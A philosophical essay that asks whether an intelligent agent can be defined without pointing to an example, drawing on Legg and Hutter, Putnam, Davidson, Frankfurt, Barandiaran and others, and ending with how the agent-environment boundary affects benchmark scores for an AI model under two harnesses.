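# Can an Intelligent Agent Be Defined Without Reference to Any Particular Agent?

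## What would it mean to define an intelligent agent without pointing to one?

An intelligent agent is, roughly, something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals and has some skill at reaching them. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the concept and mostly agree on the easy cases: humans are intelligent agents, crows and dogs are to some degree, and stones are not. It is much harder to say what humans, crows and dogs have in common that makes them intelligent agents. Part of the reason may be that people learn the concept from examples, mainly other humans. Legg and Hutter (2006) observed in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that people judge the intelligence of others from their past experience with people. That experience is of little help in judging a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

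One way to define a word is to point to an example and let it fix the meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), someone defines a foot as the present length of a certain rod. Human beings often serve as the example for "intelligent", so that an intelligent agent is something like us. This is harder than defining a foot, because a rod has one length but a human being has many traits, such as speech, two legs, a good memory for faces and difficulty with long division, and the example alone does not settle which of them matter. Psychologists once considered feats of memory and calculation hallmarks of human intelligence, as Legg and Hutter recall, but such feats are now trivial for a machine.

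A triangle can be defined without pointing to one. It is a closed plane figure with three straight sides, and a reader who had never seen one could apply that condition to a figure of any size, drawn in any material. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) offers a working definition of the same kind, in which an agent is a distinguished entity, contained within a larger system, that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. The definition mentions no species. But "perception" and "goal-directedness" need conditions of their own, and if the only way to explain them is to say "what we do when we see, or want something", the definition still relies on humans as its example.

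### Four kinds of independence

People who ask for a general definition of an intelligent agent may want one that doesn't rely on an example, but they may also mean something else. It helps to distinguish four kinds of independence.

| Independence from | What it requires | A definition that has it | A definition that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| an exemplar | The definition names no particular agent or species. | "An agent is anything that perceives, acts and pursues goals." | "An intelligent agent is anything that reasons as well as a human being." |
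| a material | The definition applies whatever the thing is made of and however it works inside. | "A clock is whatever keeps and shows the time." | "Water is H₂O." |
| a chosen standard | The verdict does not change with a choice that the definition leaves open. | "A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide." | "A gifted child is one who scores far above average." |
| examined cases | People can judge the definition good or bad without studying actual instances. | "A group", as mathematicians lay the term down in algebra. | "Gold is the element with atomic number 79." |

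A gifted child is one who is above the average of some group, but people easily overlook the choice of group. When Lewis Terman of Stanford brought Alfred Binet's intelligence test from France to the United States, he had to revise it because the age norms for French children did not suit American ones. Modern IQ scores still compare a person with a larger group. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, considered this unworkable for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology.

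Defining gold depends on examples in a different way, because chemists had to investigate actual gold to find out what it is. Reflecting on the word would not have told them. "Intelligent agent" may be a natural-kind term like "gold", or it may be a vague term that needs what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing it with an exact concept chosen for its usefulness. Which kind of term it is affects how we can judge a definition of it.

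A definition can have one of these properties and lack another. The foot depends on an exemplar but not on a material, since a plank, a fish and a column of water can all be a foot long. Defining water as H₂O refers to no particular sample but does depend on a material. Similarly, a definition of intelligence may make no reference to human beings but leave a choice unstated, so that two people who make that choice differently reach different answers.

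### Functional definition

A clock is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, so a sundial and a quartz watch both qualify. Philosophers call this a functional definition, and functionalism is the view that mental states are what they are because of the role they play, regardless of what plays it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplistic example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. A certain kind of nerve activity may play that role in human beings, while something else might play it in a silicon-based Martian. A state that can be realised in different materials is called multiply realisable.

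The philosopher Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used this possibility to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The theory requires a physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in whenever the organism is in pain, and only then. That state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and the match must also hold for any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. The theory requires such a match for every other psychological state too, so it is false if, for example, mammals and octopuses can both be hungry but hunger is physically different in the two. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced the same physical state by separate routes, as it produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells, but he thought it far more probable that it had not.

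Putnam proposed that pain is a state in a "machine table" rather than a brain state. Such a table lists, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each output. It defines the internal states only by these probabilities and leaves open what they consist of. An organism that can feel pain would have the right kind of table. Putnam expected that table to include something like a set of preferences and an ability to learn from experience, which comes close to describing an agent.

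Putnam's proposal still depends on some choices and materials. He assumed that the physical make-up of the sense organs and motor organs was specified, so only the internal make-up is left open. He also remarked that a single system can realise many tables at once, and that everything is an automaton of this kind under some description. He offered his account of pain as an empirical hypothesis to be confirmed by work on actual organisms, so the account aims to be independent of any particular material but still relies on examined cases.

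One early objection to the argument, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* traces to Jaegwon Kim, David Lewis and others, is that if all cases of memory are similar enough to deserve one name, they may also share a physical property. This is a serious objection to a claim about brains, but it matters less for definitions of agency. A definition is independent of material if it doesn't specify what agents are made of, even if every agent in the universe turns out to be made of the same stuff.

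### Actions, observations and rewards

Computer scientists usually base their definitions on a loop between an agent and its environment. Legg and Hutter take their version of the loop from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from rewards. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing.

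Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses, before the coins settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best plan is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1 − p), so 2 is a better guess than 1 when p is above two thirds. An agent that kept count of the results would eventually notice such a bias and switch to guessing 2.

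A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of interaction. "Always guess 1" and "keep count, and switch if the coins seem biased" are both policies. The rule may involve chance. For example, π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the agent's third action is a₃, given the observations, rewards and actions so far. This framework defines the agent entirely by its policy, regardless of how the agent chooses its actions or what it is made of.

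The reward stands in for a goal. Legg and Hutter did not want to build a fixed goal into each agent, since that would limit it to one task, and they could not assume that an agent understands instructions. Dog trainers face the same problem and solve it with treats. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in their 2006 paper that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the world. In humans the interpreter is built in, so touching a hot stove hurts. The most accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. Legg and Hutter include that system in the environment, because an agent in full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever.

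When rewards are added up, the ranking of agents can also depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 they are about 900 and 936. The usual way to compare such agents is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each round of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds ahead is worth about 0.42 now. But somebody has to choose γ, and the choice can change which agent ranks higher. This is a clear case of dependence on a chosen standard, and Legg and Hutter looked for a way to do without the parameter.

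### Agency, intelligence and tests

The loop makes it easier to separate three questions that are often confused: what makes something an agent, how intelligent an agent is, and how anyone can tell.

Legg and Hutter count any policy as an agent, including a program that prints the digits of the square root of e, or a person who pushes buttons on a keyboard. They propose grading agents by a measure called universal intelligence. Other researchers focus on what qualifies a system as an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and build on an account under which a system either meets the conditions for agency or does not. They regard the relation between agency and intelligence as poorly understood, including whether intelligence requires agency. A theory may therefore account well for one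 and be of little use for the other.

A definition of intelligence also differs from a test for it. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, which treats the evidence for intelligence as intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter explain the problem by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians count an infinite sequence as random when it has no significant regularity of any kind, but a practical test can only check for a finite list of regularities. If passing such a test defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that the test misses, and it would count as random. Putnam made a similar point about heat, which is molecular energy even though people can tell hot from cold without measuring that energy.

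Tests can also miss abilities that a system has. A person with a great capacity to learn but very little schooling may score badly on a test of knowledge. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the same concern about agency, because outside constraints can stop a system from acting as it otherwise could. A brain, for example, still has the capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out what it intends.

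### Simplicity as program length

A score that covers many environments has to weight them, and universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight. This requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on human judgment. The usual choice is the length of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and has unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine is one that can imitate any other, given a description of that machine as part of its input. Fix one universal machine U as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

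K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times and writing a 0 on each pass. An irregular string of the same length, such as the record of a trillion coin tosses, very likely can't be printed by any program much shorter than itself. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

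The definition also depends on which machine U is chosen, but a well-known result limits how much the choice matters. If U′ is another universal machine, some program q makes U′ imitate U, so a program written for U will run on U′ with q in front of it. Switching from U to U′ therefore adds at most the length of q to the complexity of any string, and that length is the same for every string. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the reference machine, at least for reasonable machines, where q is short.

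K also has a practical drawback in that no program can compute it for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those never stop, and there is no general method for telling which.

### The thermostat

The thermostat is the standard borderline case in this literature. It may contain a bending strip of metal or a chip, and it turns on the heating when the room's temperature falls below a set point. It fits the loop quite well. The temperature is its observation, the switch is its action, and its policy fits on one line. The reward is harder to locate because nothing in the room sends the thermostat a number. Whoever describes it as an agent has to supply a reward, such as closeness to the set point.

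John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, did much to make the thermostat case famous. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. He acknowledged that it is only slightly useful for thermostats, because their structure is already known. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for systems whose internal workings are mostly hidden.

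*Agents and Devices* (2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case. It can be described as a device that follows the rule "if the temperature is below the command, start heating", or as an agent with the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command", and the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and a "want" to reach the ground does not. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's numerical weights.

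Several recent accounts do not count the thermostat as an agent. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), its set point gives it a minimal mandate, but it does not qualify as an agent because it does not appraise what is significant. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word "agent" for systems that deliberate with a model of the world, while acknowledging that some approaches in artificial intelligence extend it to thermostats. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* excludes the thermostat because it merely reacts, and appeals partly to what most people would intuitively say. This appeal checks a definition against a case people already feel sure about, as definition by example also does.

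*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if suitably informed that its actions now had different consequences. By this criterion, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If the heater changed so that switching it on affected the room differently, the thermostat on the wall would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

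## What must a system have to count as an agent?

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent usually disagree about what an agent must have. Their lists of conditions differ partly because they started from different cases. Philosophers of action started from adult humans, who can explain what they are doing, while later writers started from spiders or bacteria. A list drawn from one of these cases may not hold for agents in general.

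### Acting for a reason

Not everything a person does is an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who coughs, blushes or thrashes about in a seizure has in some minimal sense "done" these things, but is usually passive throughout. Philosophers of action want to know how such behavior differs from actions like signing a letter or leaving a party.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, the one in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If a woman is asked why she is leaving a party, she may say that she has a train to catch. If she is asked why she knocked a cup off the table, she may say that something startled her. Both answer the question, but only the first gives a reason for acting. Anscombe used the cup example to show how hard it is to specify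 the right sense of "Why?" If "reason for acting" is explained in terms of "action", and "action" in terms of "reason for acting", the explanation is circular.

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach strikingly social. It draws on the human practice of asking one another for reasons. People know which answers give reasons because they have spent their lives giving and hearing them, so the criterion relies on human beings even when someone asks why a cat is crouching by the hedge.

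When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that a reason could not be a cause. On that view, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains the kneeling without citing the decision as its cause. Davidson did the most to overturn this consensus with that paper, which is now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

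Davidson held that whenever people act for a reason, they have a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind and believe that what they are doing is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that someone is home. For Davidson, the man does only one thing, which can be described in several ways. His reason explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler.

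Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose a pianist would like to annoy her neighbour and knows that her practising annoys him, but she is practising tonight because she has a concert tomorrow. Her wish to annoy him gives her a reason to practise, but it is not why she is practising. Davidson thought that philosophers who refused to treat reasons as causes could not explain the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason.

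Being caused by a want and a belief is not enough to make a movement intentional. In a later essay, Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and belief caused the loosening, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson came to think that nobody could define the freedom to act without appealing to intention. He also admitted in the book's introduction that his essay "Agency" leaves its central question, how to analyze agency, unanswered.

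Davidson explained how an event can be the action of someone who already has beliefs and attitudes, but not what it takes to have them. His theory doesn't mention any species, and a Martian could have primary reasons. But the attitudes he listed, including moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices, come from adult human life. This is fine in a theory of human action, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a condition for agency that covers everything that acts.

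### The spider

Harry Frankfurt made this objection in "The Problem of Action" (1978). A spider walking across a table moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, the legs move but the spider does not move them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Spiders and human beings both sometimes act and sometimes are merely moved, and the contrast is the same in both. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in human beings either.

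Frankfurt proposed that an action is behaviour under the agent's guidance. He calls behaviour purposive if its course would adjust to make up for forces that interfere with it, but not all purposive behaviour is action. Carter explains the difference using the way a person's pupils widen as the light fades. This movement is purposive, but the person does not guide it. An agent can also guide behaviour without doing anything at the time. A driver coasting downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to step in.

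Spiders might have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* gives the example of *Portia labiata*, a spider that stalks other spiders. The same slides quote Buehler, a philosopher who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions that involve concepts, but that many animals without such intentions still control their behaviour flexibly. If there is a simpler kind of intention, spiders may have it, and Frankfurt's conclusion doesn't follow. But Davidson's defenders would then have to say what this simpler kind is, and they could not base their account on how adults explain their own actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) instead finds problems with the existing versions of the guidance theory itself. It favours Anscombe's approach because that approach takes seriously an inherent difference between actions and mere movements.

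The more serious difficulty for a general definition of an agent is that Frankfurt's account already uses the word "agent". He has to separate what an agent guides from what a mechanism inside the agent controls, such as the size of the pupil. A thermostat also compensates for interference, running the heating for longer when someone opens a window. The notion of guidance does not settle whether the thermostat guides the heating, as the driver guides the car, or only reacts, as the pupil does.

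Two later philosophers tried to draw this line for simple systems. Tyler Burge, writing on primitive agency in 2009, held that an act belongs to the organism as a whole and comes from its central capacities for coordinating behaviour. He thought that a single-celled paramecium acts when it swims, although he did not think it perceives anything. His account excludes the widening of the pupil, which belongs to a subsystem, but it assumes that we can tell what makes an organism a whole.

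Fred Dretske, in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), asked why an internal state controls behaviour as it does. A thermostat's strip indicates cold, but it controls the heating only because an engineer connected it that way. A bird that gets sick from eating a certain butterfly, by contrast, learns to avoid that kind. This learning connects what the bird sees to what it does, so what its internal state indicates helps to explain its behaviour. By this standard plants are not agents, since natural selection fixed their responses, but a machine that learned might be one. Frankfurt's own example, the spider, would seem to fail Dretske's condition if it walks purely by instinct, even though it meets Frankfurt's.

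### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde collected definitions of an agent from robotics, computer science and biology, and complained that most leave "perceive", "act" and "goal" unexplained. The definitions shared the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. Barandiaran and colleagues drew three conditions from this idea and treated them as jointly necessary and sufficient.

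The first condition is individuality. A table, a pen and a lamp form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were individuals only in this way, an observer would have to distinguish them from their surroundings. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to distinguish the first, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require that the system distinguish itself from its environment.

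They call the second condition interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is an active source of its dealings with the environment. The system doesn't have to supply the energy for a movement. The wind carries a gliding bird, which makes only slight movements of its wings, but gliding is still something the bird does. Nor is it enough to test statistically whether changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings and predict them. Such a test would have trouble separating a person who dives off a cliff from a person who falls off it, because the two differ only for a split second, after which gravity moves them both.

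Barandiaran and colleagues settled for a weaker requirement, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The third line breaks the symmetry because, for some period, the system changes one of the conditions of the interaction in a way that depends on its own state. Solid ground holds the diver up until a sequence of muscle movements ends that condition and puts the diver in free fall, whereas the person who slips makes no such change.

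The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent regulates its interactions according to some norm or goal and can fall short of it. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the tremor in his hands, but the tremor is not an action because it isn't directed at anything and so can't succeed or fail. Planets don't meet the condition either, because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues applied the three conditions to five cases.

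| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve the system's own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
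| A bacterium that swims toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction. A kitten being warmed is not an agent in that interaction, but it may be one a minute later when it chases a leaf.

The norm must also belong to the system. Barandiaran and colleagues think that self-maintenance gives a living cell such a norm without any help from an observer or a designer. The cell's chemical reactions produce the membrane and the substances that keep those reactions going, and without one another the reactions would run down. Some things around the cell keep this process going and others stop it, whether or not anybody is watching. The cell therefore has to do something to go on existing, and it can fail to do it. By contrast, an onlooker can say that a river is trying to reach the sea, but nothing goes wrong for the river if someone dams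 it.

They then combine the conditions by defining an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. The network must also adjust its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of these processes. A candle flame has something like the first property, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But it does nothing to find more wax when the candle burns low, so it is not an agent. The definition avoids the kind of circularity that worried Anscombe, because none of its terms presupposes the notion of an agent.

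Barandiaran and colleagues' theory has trouble with people who act against their own survival, such as a hunger striker or a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. They can reply that habits maintain themselves just as living bodies do. Walking to work today makes it easier to walk to work tomorrow, and a person's way of life may be a network of such habits. A hunger striker maintains a commitment even though this harms his body. This reply makes the theory more plausible for human beings but harder to test, since a critic needs some independent way to tell which habits belong to the network.

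Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes in the network can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, so the definition doesn't depend on any particular material. It is less clearly independent of a particular example. It names no organism, but its idea of a norm describes the living cell with the chemistry taken out. Barandiaran and colleagues also checked their three conditions against common usage, and argued that they are sufficient because it was very difficult to conceive of a system that met them all and was not an agent, though readers who start from other cases may find such a system easier to conceive of.

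### A bacterium, a thermostat and a language model

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments attached to the cell. When the concentration of sugar is rising, it changes how often the rotation reverses, so it tends to move toward more sugar. The bacterium meets the individuality condition because its metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It is the source of the interaction because it changes its own swimming. It also satisfies the norm, since the sugar it reaches keeps its metabolism going. It can register only whether the concentration has gone up or down, and has no notion of where it is.

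Barandiaran and colleagues did not include the thermostat in their table, but it fails at least two of their three conditions. It is not an individual in their sense, because its strip, switch and casing don't produce or sustain one another, and the strip remains a strip when someone removes it. It comes closer to being a source of the interaction, because it turns on the heater and so changes how the room affects it. It is hard to say whether this is modulation or just one more step in a symmetrical exchange, and Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose. The thermostat clearly fails the third condition, because the householder picked the set point and the thermostat is no worse off in a room at 12 degrees than in one at 20.

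Suppose the thermostat ran on a battery that dies in the cold. It would then have to keep the room warm to keep working. It still would not be an agent, because its battery, strip and switch would not maintain one another. But it would be a little more like the bacterium, which suggests that agency of this kind could come in degrees.

A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time. To turn it into what the industry calls an agent, developers put it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a piece of code. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next instruction. Developers often add a store of notes, since the model keeps no record of what it has processed. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*,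 who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to run his life.

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents. It is unclear whether the individual would be the text, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware underneath, and none of these keeps itself in existence. The model's norms come from outside, from the error measure its developers used to train it, and nothing is at stake for the model when it fails. Language models come closer to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, but when it runs in a loop, its own output shapes what it reads next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and memory take it part of the way toward being the source of what it does.

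Some of their evidence is weaker than their main argument. They wrote that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, and they took this as a sign that it lacks norms. But they also reported that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. Their main argument can still hold, because a system may catch its own errors by a standard that someone else set.

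Other conditions lead to different conclusions about which systems are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves grant that it is difficult to deny agency to language models if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define functional agency by three abilities. The system must generate actions toward some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes and, as *Discovering Agents* also requires, adapt when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because it has no model of outcomes and never changes its behaviour. They place a language model higher because it tracks the context of a session and adapts to it, although they credit it only with representing correlations between prompts and responses. Their definition mentions no particular agent, but when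 they illustrate its degrees they use human beings as an exemplar, ranking them highest on every ability.

Patrick Butlin has argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. Leonard Dung prefers to rate a system separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, planning and other abilities, rather than give a single verdict on whether it is an agent. A language model with tools could then score high on planning and low on autonomy.

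These writers disagree less about what language models do than about whose goals count. Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy in means, and contrast it with the stronger autonomy in ends that Barandiaran and Almendros require. An obvious objection to the stronger requirement is that humans also get many of their goals from parents, employers and evolution. Barandiaran and colleagues answered this in 2009, arguing that a social norm may come from outside, but the individual adopts it and is then affected by success or failure. An employee who keeps missing deadlines may lose her job and her self-esteem. A language model that fails at a task is unchanged afterwards, unless its developers retrain it.

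By the same reasoning, the verdict could change if a language model in a loop had to earn the money for its own servers and would stop running if it did not. Its computing would earn the money that paid for the computing, which would bring it much closer to a self-maintaining network, although it would not be alive. So Barandiaran and Almendros's reason for excluding language models is not what the models are made of.

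The same reasoning applies well beyond language models. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that a system should not be treated as a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside. In Legg and Hutter's loop, the reward comes from the environment, so many of the policies they call agents would fail this test. Abel and colleagues dispute that a system meets any of the conditions independently of an observer's choices.

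### Groups as agents

Companies, courts and governments are useful test cases because none of the accounts above started from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), defined an agent as a system with states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on the basis of both. Their first example is a simple robot that moves around a tabletop and sets fallen cylinders upright. They then asked whether a group of people could meet these conditions.

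List and Pettit showed that a group's beliefs can't always be just a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose three directors will close a mine only if it is both dangerous and beyond repair.

| | Is the mine dangerous? | Is it beyond repair? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

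The board's majority views are inconsistent, even though each director's own views are consistent. By two votes to one, the board holds that the mine is dangerous, that it is beyond repair, and that it should stay open. To act sensibly over time, the board needs a procedure that keeps its views consistent, which means it will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. If the board votes only on the two reasons for closing the mine and draws its conclusion from them, it will close the mine although two of the three directors think it should stay open.

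Davidson's account covers a company if a company can have beliefs and favourable attitudes. List and Pettit think it can, because they identify such states by the role the states play. Tomczyk disagrees in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. She compares accounts built on intention with the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that only theirs can establish the autonomous agency of systems that contain human beings but aren't themselves human. She notes that its three conditions don't mention being alive. A company seems to fit them fairly well. Its staff make what it sells, and the sales pay their wages. It also changes its prices or products to avoid bankruptcy.

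So an account that began with the bacterium or a tabletop robot may extend to companies. But a company is an easier case than it looks, because people do its perceiving and deciding. If they all left, the company's bylaws would still exist, but nothing would act on them.

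## Where does an agent end and its environment begin?

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Legg and Hutter's loop instead starts with an agent and an environment that are already separate, so someone has to decide what belongs to each before writing down a policy.

Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it can depend on what the person is doing. Abel and colleagues take this example, which comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, from a memoir by his colleague Oskar Klein. Someone who crosses a dark room by tapping with the stick uses it like a long finger, and notices the table leg rather than the pressure on her palm. Someone who turns the stick over to see whether it is straight treats it as one more object in the room. If the stick belongs to the agent, the agent's actions are movements of the tip and its observations are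 whatever the tip touches. If it belongs to the environment, the actions are movements of the hand and the observations are pressures on the skin. The two choices give different policies for the same walk across the room. Abel and colleagues treat this as one of several choices on which agency depends.

### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, worked out which quantities in reinforcement learning depend on where the boundary is. One of Jiang's examples is a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Engineers usually shrink the high-resolution screen image before a neural network processes it. They can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which then sends out small images, or as the first thing the agent does. The program runs the same way in both cases.

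A policy's expected return is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Jiang found that moving the boundary between agent and environment doesn't change the expected return of any fixed policy, but can change the optimal policy and its return.

Legg and Hutter's game with two coins shows why. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess 1, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. But Jiang describes an extreme boundary at which the environment's state already contains the outcome of every future random event, much as a computer's memory contains the state of its random number generator. In the coin game, that state includes how the coins will land, so the optimal policy reads the result and wins a dollar every round. An actual player can't do that, but at this boundary her ignorance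 is her own limitation rather than a feature of the game. The best possible average return is therefore 50 cents a round at one boundary and a dollar at the other. Always guessing 1 earns an average of 50 cents at both, because anyone can measure its return by averaging over many rounds, without deciding where the boundary is.

Whether a learner is making mistakes can also depend on the boundary. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and a single action that gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and always predicts 0.5. If the step that erases the difference between A and B belongs to the environment, the learner faces one situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and its prediction is exactly right. If that step belongs to the agent, the correct predictions are 1 in A and 0 in B, and the learner is off by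 0.5 every time. A standard kind of theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although no reward in the example is below 0.

Jiang's Proposition 10 makes it seem doubtful that data could show which description is correct. It proves that for any amount of ordinary data, there are problems on which no algorithm can tell much better than by guessing whether the predictions a learner is able to make include the correct one. If every situation in the data is new, a reward determined by the situation looks just like a coin toss. The result doesn't apply to someone who can return to the same situation and try again, but this is usually possible only in a simulation, and returning to "the same" situation already assumes a boundary.

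Moving the boundary between agent and environment may change an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, even though the measure adds up the returns of a fixed policy. Jiang's result about fixed policies concerns a single environment, while Legg and Hutter's measure covers many. If the shrinking step moves into the agent, the new agent shrinks images in every environment it meets, including those where the fine detail matters. The old and new agents earn the same in the original game but may earn different amounts elsewhere.

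### One model, two scores

People who test AI systems have to draw this boundary in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, meant to compare how efficiently AI systems and humans learn something new. A harness is the software that runs a language model in a loop. In these games, it shows the model the state of play, passes on the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. On 3 September 2026, Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's new model had earned very different scores with two harnesses.

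ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

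| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

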